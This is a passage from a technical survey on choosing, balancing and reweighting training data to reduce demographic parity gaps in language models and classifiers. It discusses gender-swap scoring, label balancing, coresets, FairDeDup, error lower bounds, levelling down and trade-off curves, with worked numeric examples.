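$$I_{v,i} = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

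Here $f_v(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is active when the model processes a test input $x$. The sign convention differs from the earlier formula, but the calculation is otherwise the same. On the four datasets, these scores identified the harmful examples better than ordinary influence scores did.

They take about as long to compute, 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples against 1,161, not counting the inverse Hessian. A much faster filter, which took 57 seconds, leaves out the gradients and checks how strongly each training example activates the concept. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic, where nothing in the text looks evil.

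On a real collection of assistant conversations, the low-compute filter did best of all. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the whole collection raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but with an evil score of 0.8. This safety gain is small in absolute terms.

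Concepts would probably help less for demographic parity. The parity score already averages over hundreds of evaluation cases, so it is not tied to the wording of one answer. A concept direction for gender would also measure whether the model represents gender, rather than the gap in its decisions. A model can represent an applicant's gender without using it in the decision, and it can penalise career breaks without representing gender at all. Selecting against the gender concept might therefore remove biographies of women but keep the examples that teach the model to reject people with career breaks.

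## Cheaper rules based on gender-swapped text and balanced labels

Influence scores need a gradient for every training example, and deleting the highest-scoring examples often has little effect on a large language model. Two simpler families of rules score data without gradients or repeated retraining. One swaps the gender words in a text and measures how much the model's output changes. The other balances each group's labels in the training data without using the model.

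### Scoring a text by its gender-swapped copy

A counterfactual example changes only the words that mark gender, so "he explained the situation to her" becomes "she explained the situation to him". Counterfactual data augmentation gives each altered copy the original's label and trains the model on both. Every label then occurs equally often with male and female words, so those words no longer help predict the label. *FairLangProc* (2025), which presents a Python package for fairness methods, calls this two-sided augmentation and calls the version that discards the originals one-sided. Counterfactual data substitution instead keeps either the original or the copy of each text, chosen at random with equal probability.

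Two-sided augmentation doubles the dataset, and many of the copies are useless. A text with no gender words, for instance, is identical to its copy. Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, therefore score each text $s_i$ against its swapped copy $s_i'$:

$$GE(s_i) = \lVert f(s_i) - f(s_i') \rVert_2.$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If the logits are (1.0, 0.2) for the original and (0.7, 0.6) for the copy, the score is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. A high score means the classifier connects the gender words with the label, so training on a copy with the same label should help break the connection. In their data, a comment calling someone "king of the Wikipedia Nazis" scored 0.36, and a complaint about women drivers scored 0.10.

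The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier for one epoch and score every text. Repeat with five random seeds and average the scores.
2. Keep the highest-scoring $b$% of the copies.
3. Keep a random $a$% of the originals.
4. Train the classifier on the mixture.

Scoring takes five epochs of training in total, a third of one full run in most of their experiments.

The score is related to the parity gap but differs from it. Suppose swapping the words in text $i$ changes the probability of a positive prediction by $d_i$. The smooth gap between originals and copies is the absolute value of the average $d_i$, which can't exceed the average of $|d_i|$. The gap is therefore zero if every $d_i$ is zero. It is also zero if the probability rises by 0.2 for half the texts and falls by 0.2 for the rest, so a zero gap doesn't mean that swapping has no effect on individual predictions.

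A bigger limitation is that the swap changes only the gender words. If a CV screener ignores those words but rejects people with career breaks, every CV would get a swap score of zero, but the screener's gap between real men and women could still be large.

### Results on toxic and sexist text

Zayed and colleagues tested two text classifiers, BERT and the closely related RoBERTa, with five seeds each. One dataset had about 17,000 tweets labelled as sexist or not. The other two had 160,000 Wikipedia comments and 125,000 Jigsaw comments, labelled as toxic or not.

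The first experiment used all the originals plus a growing share of the copies. Adding copies in order of gender-swap score, highest first, improved parity faster than adding them at random or in order of any of three scores designed for accuracy. The exception was RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments, where two of the accuracy scores did almost as well. AUC often fell as parity improved.

The second experiment pruned the originals too. It tried 18 mixtures, with 30%, 40% or 50% of the originals and between 0% and 50% of the copies. The winner was the mixture with the best parity among those whose AUC was no more than 3% below that of the ordinary classifier. It beat full augmentation and substitution on all three datasets with both models, for demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds. The winning mixtures were also much smaller than the fully augmented datasets:

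| Dataset and model | Originals kept | Copies kept | Share of augmented dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, BERT | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Twitter, RoBERTa | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Wikipedia, BERT | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Wikipedia, RoBERTa | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Jigsaw, BERT | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Jigsaw, RoBERTa | 40% | 50% | 45% |

The 3% was a limit on the search, so the method would have met it whenever any mixture did. The comparison with full augmentation slightly favors the method, because full augmentation had no mixture to tune. Randomly chosen copies, after the same search, also did fairly well against full augmentation, so some of the gain came from pruning and tuning alone. But the score clearly contributed something, because mixtures with the lowest-scoring copies gave the worst fairness. The search needs the most compute of any part of the method, since 18 mixtures with five seeds each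 take 90 training runs.

The main weakness is that Zayed and colleagues measured parity by comparing artificial template sentences with and without the gender words swapped, which closely resembles the difference the classifiers were trained to ignore. Both versions of a template should get the same label, so a perfect classifier would have no gap, and achieving parity on this test doesn't require sacrificing accuracy. The results are good evidence that the classifiers depended less on gender words, but only weak evidence about comments that also differ in other ways.

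The scores were fairly stable across seeds. More than 60% of the texts in the top 10% for a single seed were also in the top 10% by average score, and for the top 30% the overlap was above 80%. Some of this agreement is automatic, since a text without gender words always scores zero.

### Errors in the swapped text

Zayed and colleagues treated gender as binary, which is almost unavoidable when swapping words between two lists. They swapped names as well as pronouns, and swapping names can change more than gender. One of their examples turns "Kate" into "Kareem", which probably also changes the person's apparent ethnicity. Another turns the complaint about women drivers into one about men drivers and keeps the label "sexist", which is at least debatable.

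Simpler swaps miss more clues to gender. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a swap that uses a fixed word list, with rules for ambiguous words such as "her", which can correspond to "him" or "his". It leaves names and indirect clues unchanged, and it swaps the gender of everyone in the text. It would turn a woman's reference letter about a man into a man's letter about a woman, so an evaluation could not separate the effect of the applicant's gender from that of the referee's.

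Clumsy copies matter more when the model has to write text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model ranks a meaningful phrase above a meaningless one. Training on plain swapped sentences lowered GPT-2's score from 77.5 to 69.6. The team then had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, and removed the 30% of rewrites whose meaning the target model was least certain of. After training on the rest, GPT-2 scored 75.3. Its preference for stereotyped phrases fell from 63.2% to 56.1%, compared with 57.3% after plain swapping, where 50% means no preference.

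These tests measure stereotypes, so they do not show whether a parity gap changes. In biography classification, the rewritten sentences reduced the difference in true positive rates about as much as plain swapping did. Rewriting therefore seems to help mainly by preserving the model's language ability.

### Balancing labels across groups

If the training examples already have group labels, an engineer can balance them by counting. Suppose a hiring dataset has 500 men, 300 of them with positive labels, and 500 women, 200 of them with positive labels. The base rates are 60% and 40%. There are several ways to equalize them by deleting examples:

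| Deletion | Men left (positive) | Women left (positive) | Examples removed | Overall positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 (300) | 500 (200) | 0 | 50% |
| 100 positive men and 100 negative women | 400 (200) | 400 (200) | 200 | 50% |
| Positive men only | 333 (133) | 500 (200) | 167 | 40% |
| Negative women only | 500 (300) | 333 (200) | 167 | 60% |

The third row comes from solving $(300-x)/(500-x) = 0.4$, which gives $x \approx 167$. This deletes 33 fewer examples than equalizing at 50%, but the model learns from data in which a smaller share of people succeed, and will probably shortlist fewer people of both sexes. Equalizing at 50% is therefore generally better for an engineer who cares about the number of shortlisted applicants. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing avoids this choice by keeping all 1,000 examples and the overall rate of 50%. It gives positive men and negative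 women a weight of 0.83 and everyone else a weight of 1.25.

*Balancing out Bias* (2021), which compares ways of balancing data for text classifiers, points out that equalizing group sizes ignores the correlation between group and label. In the hiring data, the numbers of men and women are already equal, so this rule would change nothing. Selecting equal numbers from every combination of group and label removes the correlation, but the rarest combination limits how many examples can be kept. If only 20 women had positive labels, 80 of the 1,000 examples would remain.

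*FairBalance* (2021) uses weights to give every group equal totals of positive and negative labels. It guarantees only a partial form of equalized odds, and only on the training data for predictors whose errors average zero.

### Why a gap can remain after balancing

Equal label rates in training do not guarantee equal positive prediction rates in use, partly because deleting training examples does not change the people the model will be used on. If the applicants' base rates differ, as in the original hiring data, a screener with the same error rates for both sexes will still shortlist men more often.

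Even if groups of applicants have equal base rates, the model can make different errors for each group, because some features still correlate with group membership or because the pretrained model is already biased.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested how often balancing works. In one experiment, BERT predicted whether Amazon reviews were helpful. The researchers added one of two endings to common words, as an artificial group marker correlated with the label. Balancing only the labels gave an equalized-odds gap of 0.542, while balancing the combinations of label and marker reduced it to 0.060. Both models were weak classifiers, with accuracies of 55.8% and 58.3% respectively on reviews where the marker and label were unrelated.

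Balancing worked less well on real data. In photographs of celebrities, about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. Balancing hair colour and sex about halved an image classifier's equalized-odds gap, from 0.243 to 0.125. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from other attributes correlated with both hair colour and sex. In support of this, adding a second correlated feature in a controlled experiment with handwritten digits left a gap that balancing could not remove.

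Balancing can also create a correlation between sex and a relevant trait such as skill. Suppose the men and women in the hiring data are equally skilled, but past managers demanded more skill from women. Deleting men with positive labels removes mostly skilled men, and deleting women with negative labels removes mostly less skilled women. The remaining women are then more skilled on average than the remaining men. If the engineer adds a penalty for unequal predictions, training will push the model to ignore skill, because skill now predicts sex. Schrouff and colleagues found this kind of interference in the review data, where the penalty worked better without balancing. Engineers should try the two remedies separately before combining them.

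### Greedy pruning of the examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, gave models 80 such examples, asked them to generate 5,000 similar rows, and trained ordinary classifiers on those rows. The generated rows largely reproduced the bias in the prompt. The share of women with high incomes in the generated rows rose with the share in the examples, and it rose more steeply with 80 examples than with 20.

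The pruning rule selects examples without running a model. It measures the difference between the groups' positive label rates in the prompt, deletes the example whose removal leaves the smallest absolute difference, and repeats until the difference is at most 0.02.

For example, suppose the prompt describes 40 men, 24 of them positive, and 40 women, 16 of them positive. At first, deleting a positive man or a negative woman narrows the difference by the same amount. If a positive man is deleted first, deleting another narrows it slightly more than deleting a negative woman would, because fewer men remain. The rule therefore keeps deleting positive men and stops after 13 deletions, leaving 11 positives among 27 men. Like the one-sided deletion in the hiring data, this lowers the overall positive rate to about 40%. The rule also does not distinguish between positive men, since deleting any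 of them has the same effect on the count.

Recasens and colleagues tested the rule on prompts in which 30% of the examples were deliberately biased. They trained random forests on the generated rows and measured the absolute parity gap on real data. They compared married women from the United States with everyone else in Census Income, and African-Americans with everyone else in COMPAS.

| Generating model and dataset | No pruning | Random subset of the same size | Greedy pruning |
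|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B, Census Income | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Granite-8B, COMPAS | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, Census Income | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, COMPAS | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-70B, Census Income | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-70B, COMPAS | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Greedy pruning gave a smaller gap than a random subset every time, usually with similar macro-F1. But for Granite-8B on COMPAS, random deletion achieved four fifths of the improvement, so comparing greedy pruning only with the unpruned prompt would have exaggerated the rule's effect.

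The Qwen-70B results show two ways the rule can fail. On Census Income, the rule almost eliminated the parity gap, but the difference in true positive rates rose from 0.09 to 0.36. On COMPAS, the pruned prompt was within 0.02 of parity, yet the rows that Qwen-70B generated from it had a gap of 0.61. The model had produced a gap of 0.51 even from prompts with no deliberately biased examples.

### Fair Wasserstein Coresets

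Deleting examples to balance the labels can unbalance other features. In *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023) try to prevent this by building a coreset, a small weighted dataset that stands in for a large one, that resembles the original data as closely as parity allows. Their method creates synthetic examples for the coreset, so it replaces the original data rather than pruning it.

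The method minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the two datasets, the least total cost of moving the weight of the original rows onto the synthetic ones, where moving weight further costs more. For every group $d$ and label $y$, the weighted label rates must also satisfy

$$\left|\frac{p(y \mid d)}{p_T(y)} - 1\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $p_T(y)$ is a target rate. With a target of 50% and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each group's positive rate must lie between 45% and 55%.

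The algorithm first fixes a group and a label for each synthetic example. It then alternates between two steps. The first step assigns the original rows to synthetic examples, keeping the total distance between them as small as the constraint allows, and weights each synthetic example by the amount assigned to it. The second step moves each synthetic example's features to the centre of the rows assigned to it. Without the constraint, this is essentially K-means clustering.

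Xiong and colleagues trained small neural networks on coresets from four tabular datasets, including Census Income and German Credit. The coresets gave trade-offs between parity and AUC that were as good as or better than those of competing small datasets. On average, disparity was 53% lower than with the competitors, or 18% lower when the competitors also had a fairness correction.

They also turned Census Income rows into text and gave 16 coreset examples to two OpenAI models as a prompt, with 200 test cases.

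| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No examples | 53.6% | 0.040 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Balanced examples | 58.0% | 0.019 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Coreset examples | 55.0% | 0.010 |
| GPT-4 | No examples | 76.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | Balanced examples | 74.4% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | Coreset examples | 65.2% | 0.27 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely better than guessing, so its small gaps mean little. For GPT-4, the coreset reduced the gap by 0.06 more than ordinary balanced examples did, but lowered accuracy by another nine points. This is a poor trade-off, and 200 test cases are too few to be confident that the extra reduction is real.

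The method would also be awkward for instruction data, because the average of two CVs is a list of numbers, not a CV. A variant takes its features only from existing rows but can attach them to a different group or label, so an engineer would still need to check that each text matches its label.

### FairDeDup

Most large datasets have no group labels to balance. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for labels by changing how near-duplicates are removed. It modifies SemDeDup, which clusters embeddings, finds groups of very similar examples within each cluster, and keeps only the example in each group that is farthest from the cluster's centre. Which example is kept hardly affects performance, so FairDeDup makes that choice to improve representation.

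FairDeDup uses short captions for 110 combinations of characteristics such as age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity. For each cluster, it tracks how closely the images kept so far match each caption. It then keeps the image in the next set of near-duplicates that best matches the least represented caption. Tracking each cluster separately stops the algorithm from compensating for a shortage of female doctors with extra female nurses.

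The main experiment used LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, of which 375 million pairs were still available. Both methods removed half of the data. CLIP models, which match images to text, then performed almost as well as one trained on everything. The fairness results, where lower is better, were mixed:

| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: mean difference in true positive rates | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
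| Gender: largest difference | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Middle-aged and younger: mean difference | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older: mean difference | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Gender: skew in image search | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Race: skew in image search | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age: skew in image search | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

The first four rows concern the recognition of 52 kinds of people, mostly by occupation. The last three are closer to demographic parity. They compare each group's share of the top 1,000 search results with its share of the image collection, and a skew of 0.123 means one group appears about 13% too often. FairDeDup reduced the harm that ordinary deduplication did to gender fairness. For age, compared with SemDeDup, it widened the mean difference between middle-aged and younger people but cut the largest difference between middle-aged and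 older people from 0.248 to 0.153. Only one model was trained on each dataset, so differences of a few thousandths could easily be noise.

FairDeDup has two limitations that would also apply to text. It cannot balance men and women if the clustering has put them in separate clusters, and it inherits any bias in the embedding model. Instruction data adds a further problem because FairDeDup balances the groups that appear in the examples without accounting for the decisions made about them. From a set of near-identical hiring examples, it might keep more examples about women, but only ones in which the woman is rejected. An engineer would have to balance the responses as well, which again requires labels for the examples that contain a decision.

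## What selection for parity costs in overall performance

A model fine-tuned on data selected for parity can perform worse than one fine-tuned on the whole pool for three reasons. It is trained on fewer examples, the selection may have discarded examples that were useful for learning the task but didn't narrow the gap between groups, and parity requires some wrong decisions if the groups have different base rates. Keeping more of the pool can reduce the first loss, and including accuracy in the selection objective can reduce the second, but no choice of training data can avoid the third.

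### Separating the losses

Training on other subsets of the same size separates the effect of size from the effect of selection. In SHED's experiments with LLaMA-7B, training on 10,000 random examples from the MMLU pool gave a score 6.6 points below training on the whole pool, while training on 10,000 examples chosen for accuracy gave a score 0.8 points below. If training on 10,000 examples chosen for parity gave a score 4.6 points below, about 0.8 points of the drop would come from the smaller size and 3.8 from choosing for parity instead of accuracy. The conflict between parity and the labels would not affect this comparison, because it appears only on the task where parity applies, such as shortlisting, and MMLU does not involve decisions about two groups of people.

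How much selecting for fairness reduces overall performance depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found that on Census Income, it lost almost no accuracy until only about 20% of the data was left, while random pruning lost a lot. On their text dataset, heavy fairness pruning was no better than random pruning.

### A lower bound on error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum for the errors that parity requires. The proof is short. Wrong rejections push a group's positive prediction rate $r_a$ below its base rate $p_a$, and wrong acceptances push it above. If a model wrongly rejects 10 of 100 men and wrongly shortlists 4, the shortlist has 6 fewer men than are qualified, and the model has made 14 errors. The two rates can therefore never differ by more than the group's error rate $e_a$:

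$$|r_a - p_a| \le e_a.$$

The difference between the two base rates is at most the sum of three distances, from $p_1$ to $r_1$, from $r_1$ to $r_2$, and from $r_2$ to $p_2$:

$$|p_1 - p_2| \le e_1 + |r_1 - r_2| + e_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_1 + e_2 \ge |p_1 - p_2| - |r_1 - r_2|.$$

The group errors add up to at least the base-rate difference minus the parity gap.

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women sum to at least 20%, so the average error rate is at least 10%. Allowing a gap of 5 percentage points between the shortlisting rates lowers that minimum to 7.5%. A model can reach the 10% minimum by shortlisting 50 of each sex, rejecting 10 qualified men and accepting 10 unqualified women. It can also shortlist 60 of each, with all 20 errors among the women, or 40 of each, with all 20 among the men.

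When the groups differ in size, these choices affect overall accuracy very differently. With 900 men and 100 women, shortlisting 60% of each sex produces 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and shortlisting 40% of each produces 180. A procedure that maximises overall accuracy under parity will therefore concentrate the errors in the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon point out that the overall error can look small even when a minority's error is large.

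They also measured the trade-off on Census Income, where the base rates in their data were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a neural network with a penalty that grows when a second network can predict a person's sex from the first network's internal features. This method does not select data, but the bound applies to any classifier. The last column gives the bound for each row's gap.

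| Penalty strength | Overall error | Parity gap | Sum of group errors | Minimum possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 5 increases the minimum sum of errors by 0.157 but the actual sum by only 0.020. The network already made many errors, and training could narrow the gap largely by changing which errors it made. Because the bound applies to the total number of errors, it is little help in predicting how many more errors a mediocre model must make. A perfect model has no errors to rearrange, so its errors must rise by the full minimum. This suggests that experiments with weak classifiers understate how much parity would reduce a good classifier's performance.

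### Equal base rates and biased labels

When the base rates are equal, as in the gender-swapped templates of Zayed and colleagues, the bound is zero and parity need not reduce overall performance.

The bound is misleading when the labels are biased. If the labels come from managers who hired all 60 qualified men but only 30 of the 60 qualified women, a model that judges every applicant correctly satisfies parity, yet its measured accuracy is only 85%. It loses the other 15% only because the 30 qualified women who were not hired are labelled as unqualified.

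Correcting wrong labels in the training data can directly improve performance. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, use influence scores to estimate how fairness would change if a training example had a different label, group or features. They argue that correcting a wrong label in the disadvantaged group improves the model's performance for that group. An engineer will see the improvement only if the test labels are correct too.

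It can be hard to know which situation a dataset is in. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) discusses postpartum depression. If the condition really is more common in a minority group and the records are accurate, reweighing the training data will lower that group's predicted risk and the model will miss more cases. But if doctors screen the minority less often, the condition will look rarer there than it is, and reweighing may correct part of the error. A hospital can't tell which is true from the records alone. It would have to do something like screen a random sample of patients from both groups.

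### The claim of fairness at no cost

Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, claim that the right training weights can often improve fairness without any loss of performance. For each training example $i$, they estimate how removing it would change the fairness gap ($F_i$) and the loss ($U_i$), both measured on a validation set. If $G$ is the current gap, they then choose how much weight $w_i$ to take away from each example by solving

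$$\min \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i F_i = -G, \quad \sum_i w_i U_i \le 0, \quad 0 \le w_i \le 1.$$

A weight reduction of 1 removes the example, so reducing weights is a softer form of pruning. The reductions must close the gap without raising the loss, and the goal is to find the set that does this while changing the data least. Suppose removing example A narrows the gap by 0.02 but raises the loss by 0.01, while removing B narrows the gap by 0.01 and lowers the loss by 0.01. Removing A alone would violate the constraint on loss, but removing both narrows the gap by 0.03 and leaves the loss unchanged. If no solution closes the whole gap, a second version of the problem reduces it as far as possible within a limit on the total weight removed.

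Li and Liu prove that some improvement of this kind exists, according to the influence estimates, under four conditions:

- The training loss is smooth and strictly convex.
- A small change in the parameters can still reduce the gap.
- The gradient of the gap is not a multiple of the gradient of the validation loss.
- The gradients of the training examples together cover every direction in parameter space.

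Logistic regression on a large table can meet all of these conditions. For small neural networks, Li and Liu scored and retrained only the last layer, which keeps the problem convex. Full fine-tuning of a language model with 7 billion parameters on 70,000 instructions cannot meet the last condition, because 70,000 gradients span at most 70,000 directions. Parity might still improve without lowering overall performance, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

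In experiments on four tabular datasets, the method usually narrowed the gap while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In a few cases, accuracy fell slightly while fairness improved a lot. On Census Income, the influence estimates precisely predicted the effect of deleting single rows. For groups of 250 rows, the predictions still correlated well with the real effects but had larger errors, so Li and Liu added two settings to the constraints and tuned them on the validation set.

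The "no cost" claim is mainly about equality of opportunity, which a perfect classifier satisfies. For demographic parity, the theorem promises only that some reduction in the gap is free, and Li and Liu accept that closing it completely will cost accuracy when base rates differ. The bound shows how much for their four datasets:

| Dataset and attribute | Base rates | Minimum average of the group errors at parity |
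|---|---|---|
| Census Income, sex | 31.2% and 11.3% | 10.0% |
| COMPAS, race | 60.9% and 51.8% | 4.6% |
| Communities and Crime, share of Black residents | 88.7% and 53.7% | 17.5% |
| German Credit, age | 74.2% and 64.3% | 5.0% |

Li and Liu reply to Zhao and Gordon that the bound assumes a fixed data distribution, whereas reweighing changes the distribution. But reweighing changes only the training data, and the bound concerns the people on whom the model is tested and their labels. The bound therefore applies to any model that satisfies parity on the original test set, however it was trained.

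The BERT results of Sattigeri and colleagues partly support the distinction between demographic parity and equalized odds. Balanced accuracy fell when they edited the linear classifier to reduce its parity gap, but rose from 57.3 to 58.6 when they aimed for equalized odds instead. It also rose slightly when they edited the multilayer classifier for equalized odds. With trigger tokens, balanced accuracy fell under both objectives.

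### Levelling down

If a model shortlists 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, it can reach parity by shortlisting 15 more women or by rejecting 15 more men. The parity value function gives both outcomes the same perfect score. Closing a gap by treating the better-treated group worse is called levelling down. Pruning can easily cause it, for instance by deleting only the records of successful men from a hiring dataset.

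Ionescu and colleagues show how large the effect can be with Kamiran and Calders's reweighing. They simulated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people with accurate labels. In one condition, a minority making up 20% of the population had a 13.5% chance of some event, such as a disease, and everyone else had a 10% chance. These are the average results for logistic regression:

| | Before reweighing | After reweighing |
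|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, minority | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Positive predictions, majority | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| Share of cases missed, minority | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Share of cases missed, majority | 41.0% | 38.9% |

The parity gap fell from 4.1 points to 2.1, and the difference in missed cases fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. About three quarters of each reduction came from worse results for the minority, for whom the model missed 82 more cases per 10,000 people. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so no one would have noticed this decline from that figure alone.

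The minority loses most because reweighing pulls each group's predictions towards the rate for the whole population, which is 10.7% here and close to the majority's. On the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the minority's predictions move down by 0.26 and the majority's move up by about 0.08. When the group with the higher rate was the majority, its share of missed cases rose by 2.0 points instead of 6.1.

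The minority's losses appeared with all six kinds of classifier tested, including random forests and a small neural network. With a decision tree, reweighing turned a 0.3-point difference in missed cases into a 4.3-point difference in the opposite direction. The simulated classifiers received group membership as an input, and no other input was related to it. A language model reading CVs would pick up many indirect clues to group membership, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

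Results for each group reveal levelling down immediately. An engineer can report both groups' positive prediction rates, true positive rates and false positive rates before and after selection, and calculate

$$\text{share from levelling down} = \frac{\text{fall in the higher positive prediction rate}}{\text{fall in the parity gap}}.$$

If the men's rate falls from 0.60 to 0.57 and the women's rises from 0.45 to 0.54, the gap shrinks by 0.12, and levelling down accounts for a quarter of that reduction.

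A high share is not always a fault. If the company has exactly 105 places on its shortlist, it cannot add women without removing men. Past managers may also have favoured men, making the men's rate too high. In medical screening, by contrast, detecting more cases in one group does not require missing more in another. An engineer there could reject any training set that lowers either group's true positive rate by more than, say, two points.

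### Drawing a trade-off curve

The size of the subset and the weight on fairness both affect the outcome, so an engineer should vary them together. With accuracy and parity scores already computed for each example or cluster, this takes four steps:

1. Choose a few subset sizes and a few values of $w$, the weight on the gap in the objective.
2. For each combination, select a subset and fine-tune the model on it with several random seeds.
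3. Plot the average performance against the average gap, both measured on the evaluation set.
4. Discard every combination that another one beats or equals on both measures. The remaining points form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier.

Four sizes, four weights and three seeds take 48 fine-tuning runs. An invented set of results shows what they might look like:

| Share of pool kept | $w$ | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | On the curve? |
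|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 80.0% | 0.150 | Yes |
| 40% | 0 | 79.5% | 0.145 | Yes |
| 40% | 1 | 79.0% | 0.080 | Yes |
| 40% | 4 | 76.5% | 0.030 | Yes |
| 10% | 0 | 78.0% | 0.140 | No |
| 10% | 1 | 76.0% | 0.050 | No |
| 10% | 4 | 68.0% | 0.010 | Yes |

Here the 10% subsets are a poor choice unless computing time is very scarce or the gap has to be almost zero. Keeping 40% of the data with $w = 1$ gives a smaller gap and higher accuracy than keeping 10% with $w = 0$.

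The simplest way to choose a setting is to fix the largest acceptable performance loss and then take the smallest gap within it. With a limit of two points, the choice is 40% with $w = 1$, and with a limit of four, it is 40% with $w = 4$. Zayed and colleagues chose their mixtures this way. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds the limit into one version of its influence-based reweighing, which looks for the fairest weights that keep performance above $(1-\tau)$ times its original value. Another version, which gives each harmful example its own weight, reduced unfairness by more than half in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and fairness measure, using logistic regression on seven tabular datasets.

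Looking for the point where the curve turns steep helps when no limit was fixed in advance. In Zhao and Gordon's results, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 cut the gap by 0.081 and added 0.4 points of error. Raising it from 5 to 50 cut the gap by only another 0.004 and added 3.5 points, which almost nobody would consider worthwhile. A difference of 0.004 is well within the noise of an evaluation set with 500 people per group, so points that close together have effectively the same gap. The best of many noisy points usually looks better than it is, so the figures to report are the chosen model's results on the test set.

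### Reported costs

The studies measure performance and fairness in different ways, so the table summarizes what each one found but does not rank them. Where a study reports many results, its row gives one typical or prominent result.

| Study | Model and data | Performance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders | Decision tree, Census Income | Accuracy 86.1% to 84.3% | Parity gap 0.165 to 0.033 |
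| Pombal and colleagues | Tree ensembles, bank fraud | Less than 1 point lower | Parity ratio up 40 points |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver | Tree ensemble, German Credit by age | Macro-F1 0.524 to 0.353 | Equalized-odds gap 0.345 to 0.003 |
| Li and Liu | Logistic regression and small networks, tabular data | Accuracy usually unchanged or higher | Smaller gaps in most cases |
| Zhao and Gordon | Neural network, Census Income | Accuracy 84.3% to 83.4% | Parity gap 0.189 to 0.032 |
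| Ionescu and colleagues | Logistic regression, simulated data | Accuracy changed by under 0.1 points | Parity gap 0.041 to 0.021 |
| Wang and colleagues | Small network, Census Income | Similar to accuracy pruning with over 20% kept | Much smaller gap with under 40% kept |
| Sattigeri and colleagues | BERT with a linear layer, online comments | Balanced accuracy 58.4% to 57.1% | Parity gap 0.246 to 0.011 |
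| Zayed and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa, tweets and comments | AUC at most 3% lower | Better parity than full augmentation |
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4 with examples in the prompt, Census Income as text | Accuracy 76.5% to 65.2% | Parity gap 0.42 to 0.27 |

Most of the losses are small, but weak classifiers and equal base rates make the loss look smaller in some rows than it may be in practice. AUC, the performance measure that Zayed and colleagues used, can hide the loss entirely. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are qualified for a job. A model ranks every qualified applicant above every unqualified one, but puts 20 of the qualified men below the other qualified applicants. Shortlisting the top 80 applicants selects 40 men and 40 women, which satisfies parity. AUC is a perfect 1, yet the model wrongly rejects 20 of the 200 applicants.

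It is unknown how much overall performance an instruction-tuned model loses when its training data is selected for parity. But an engineer can easily calculate the model's minimum error under parity before any training, because it depends only on the base rates in the evaluation set and the parity gap they will accept.

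## Testing the selected dataset against controls

A model fine-tuned on a parity-selected subset can have a smaller gap for reasons unrelated to the parity scores. Training on less data can shrink the gap by itself, any sensible selection method may remove bad examples, and a single run can show a smaller gap by chance. To tell these explanations apart, an engineer has to also train on control datasets and repeat every run.

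### The protocol

For 4,000 instructions selected from a pool of 70,000, the test could go like this:

1. Before scoring anything, set aside test cases that will play no part in the selection.
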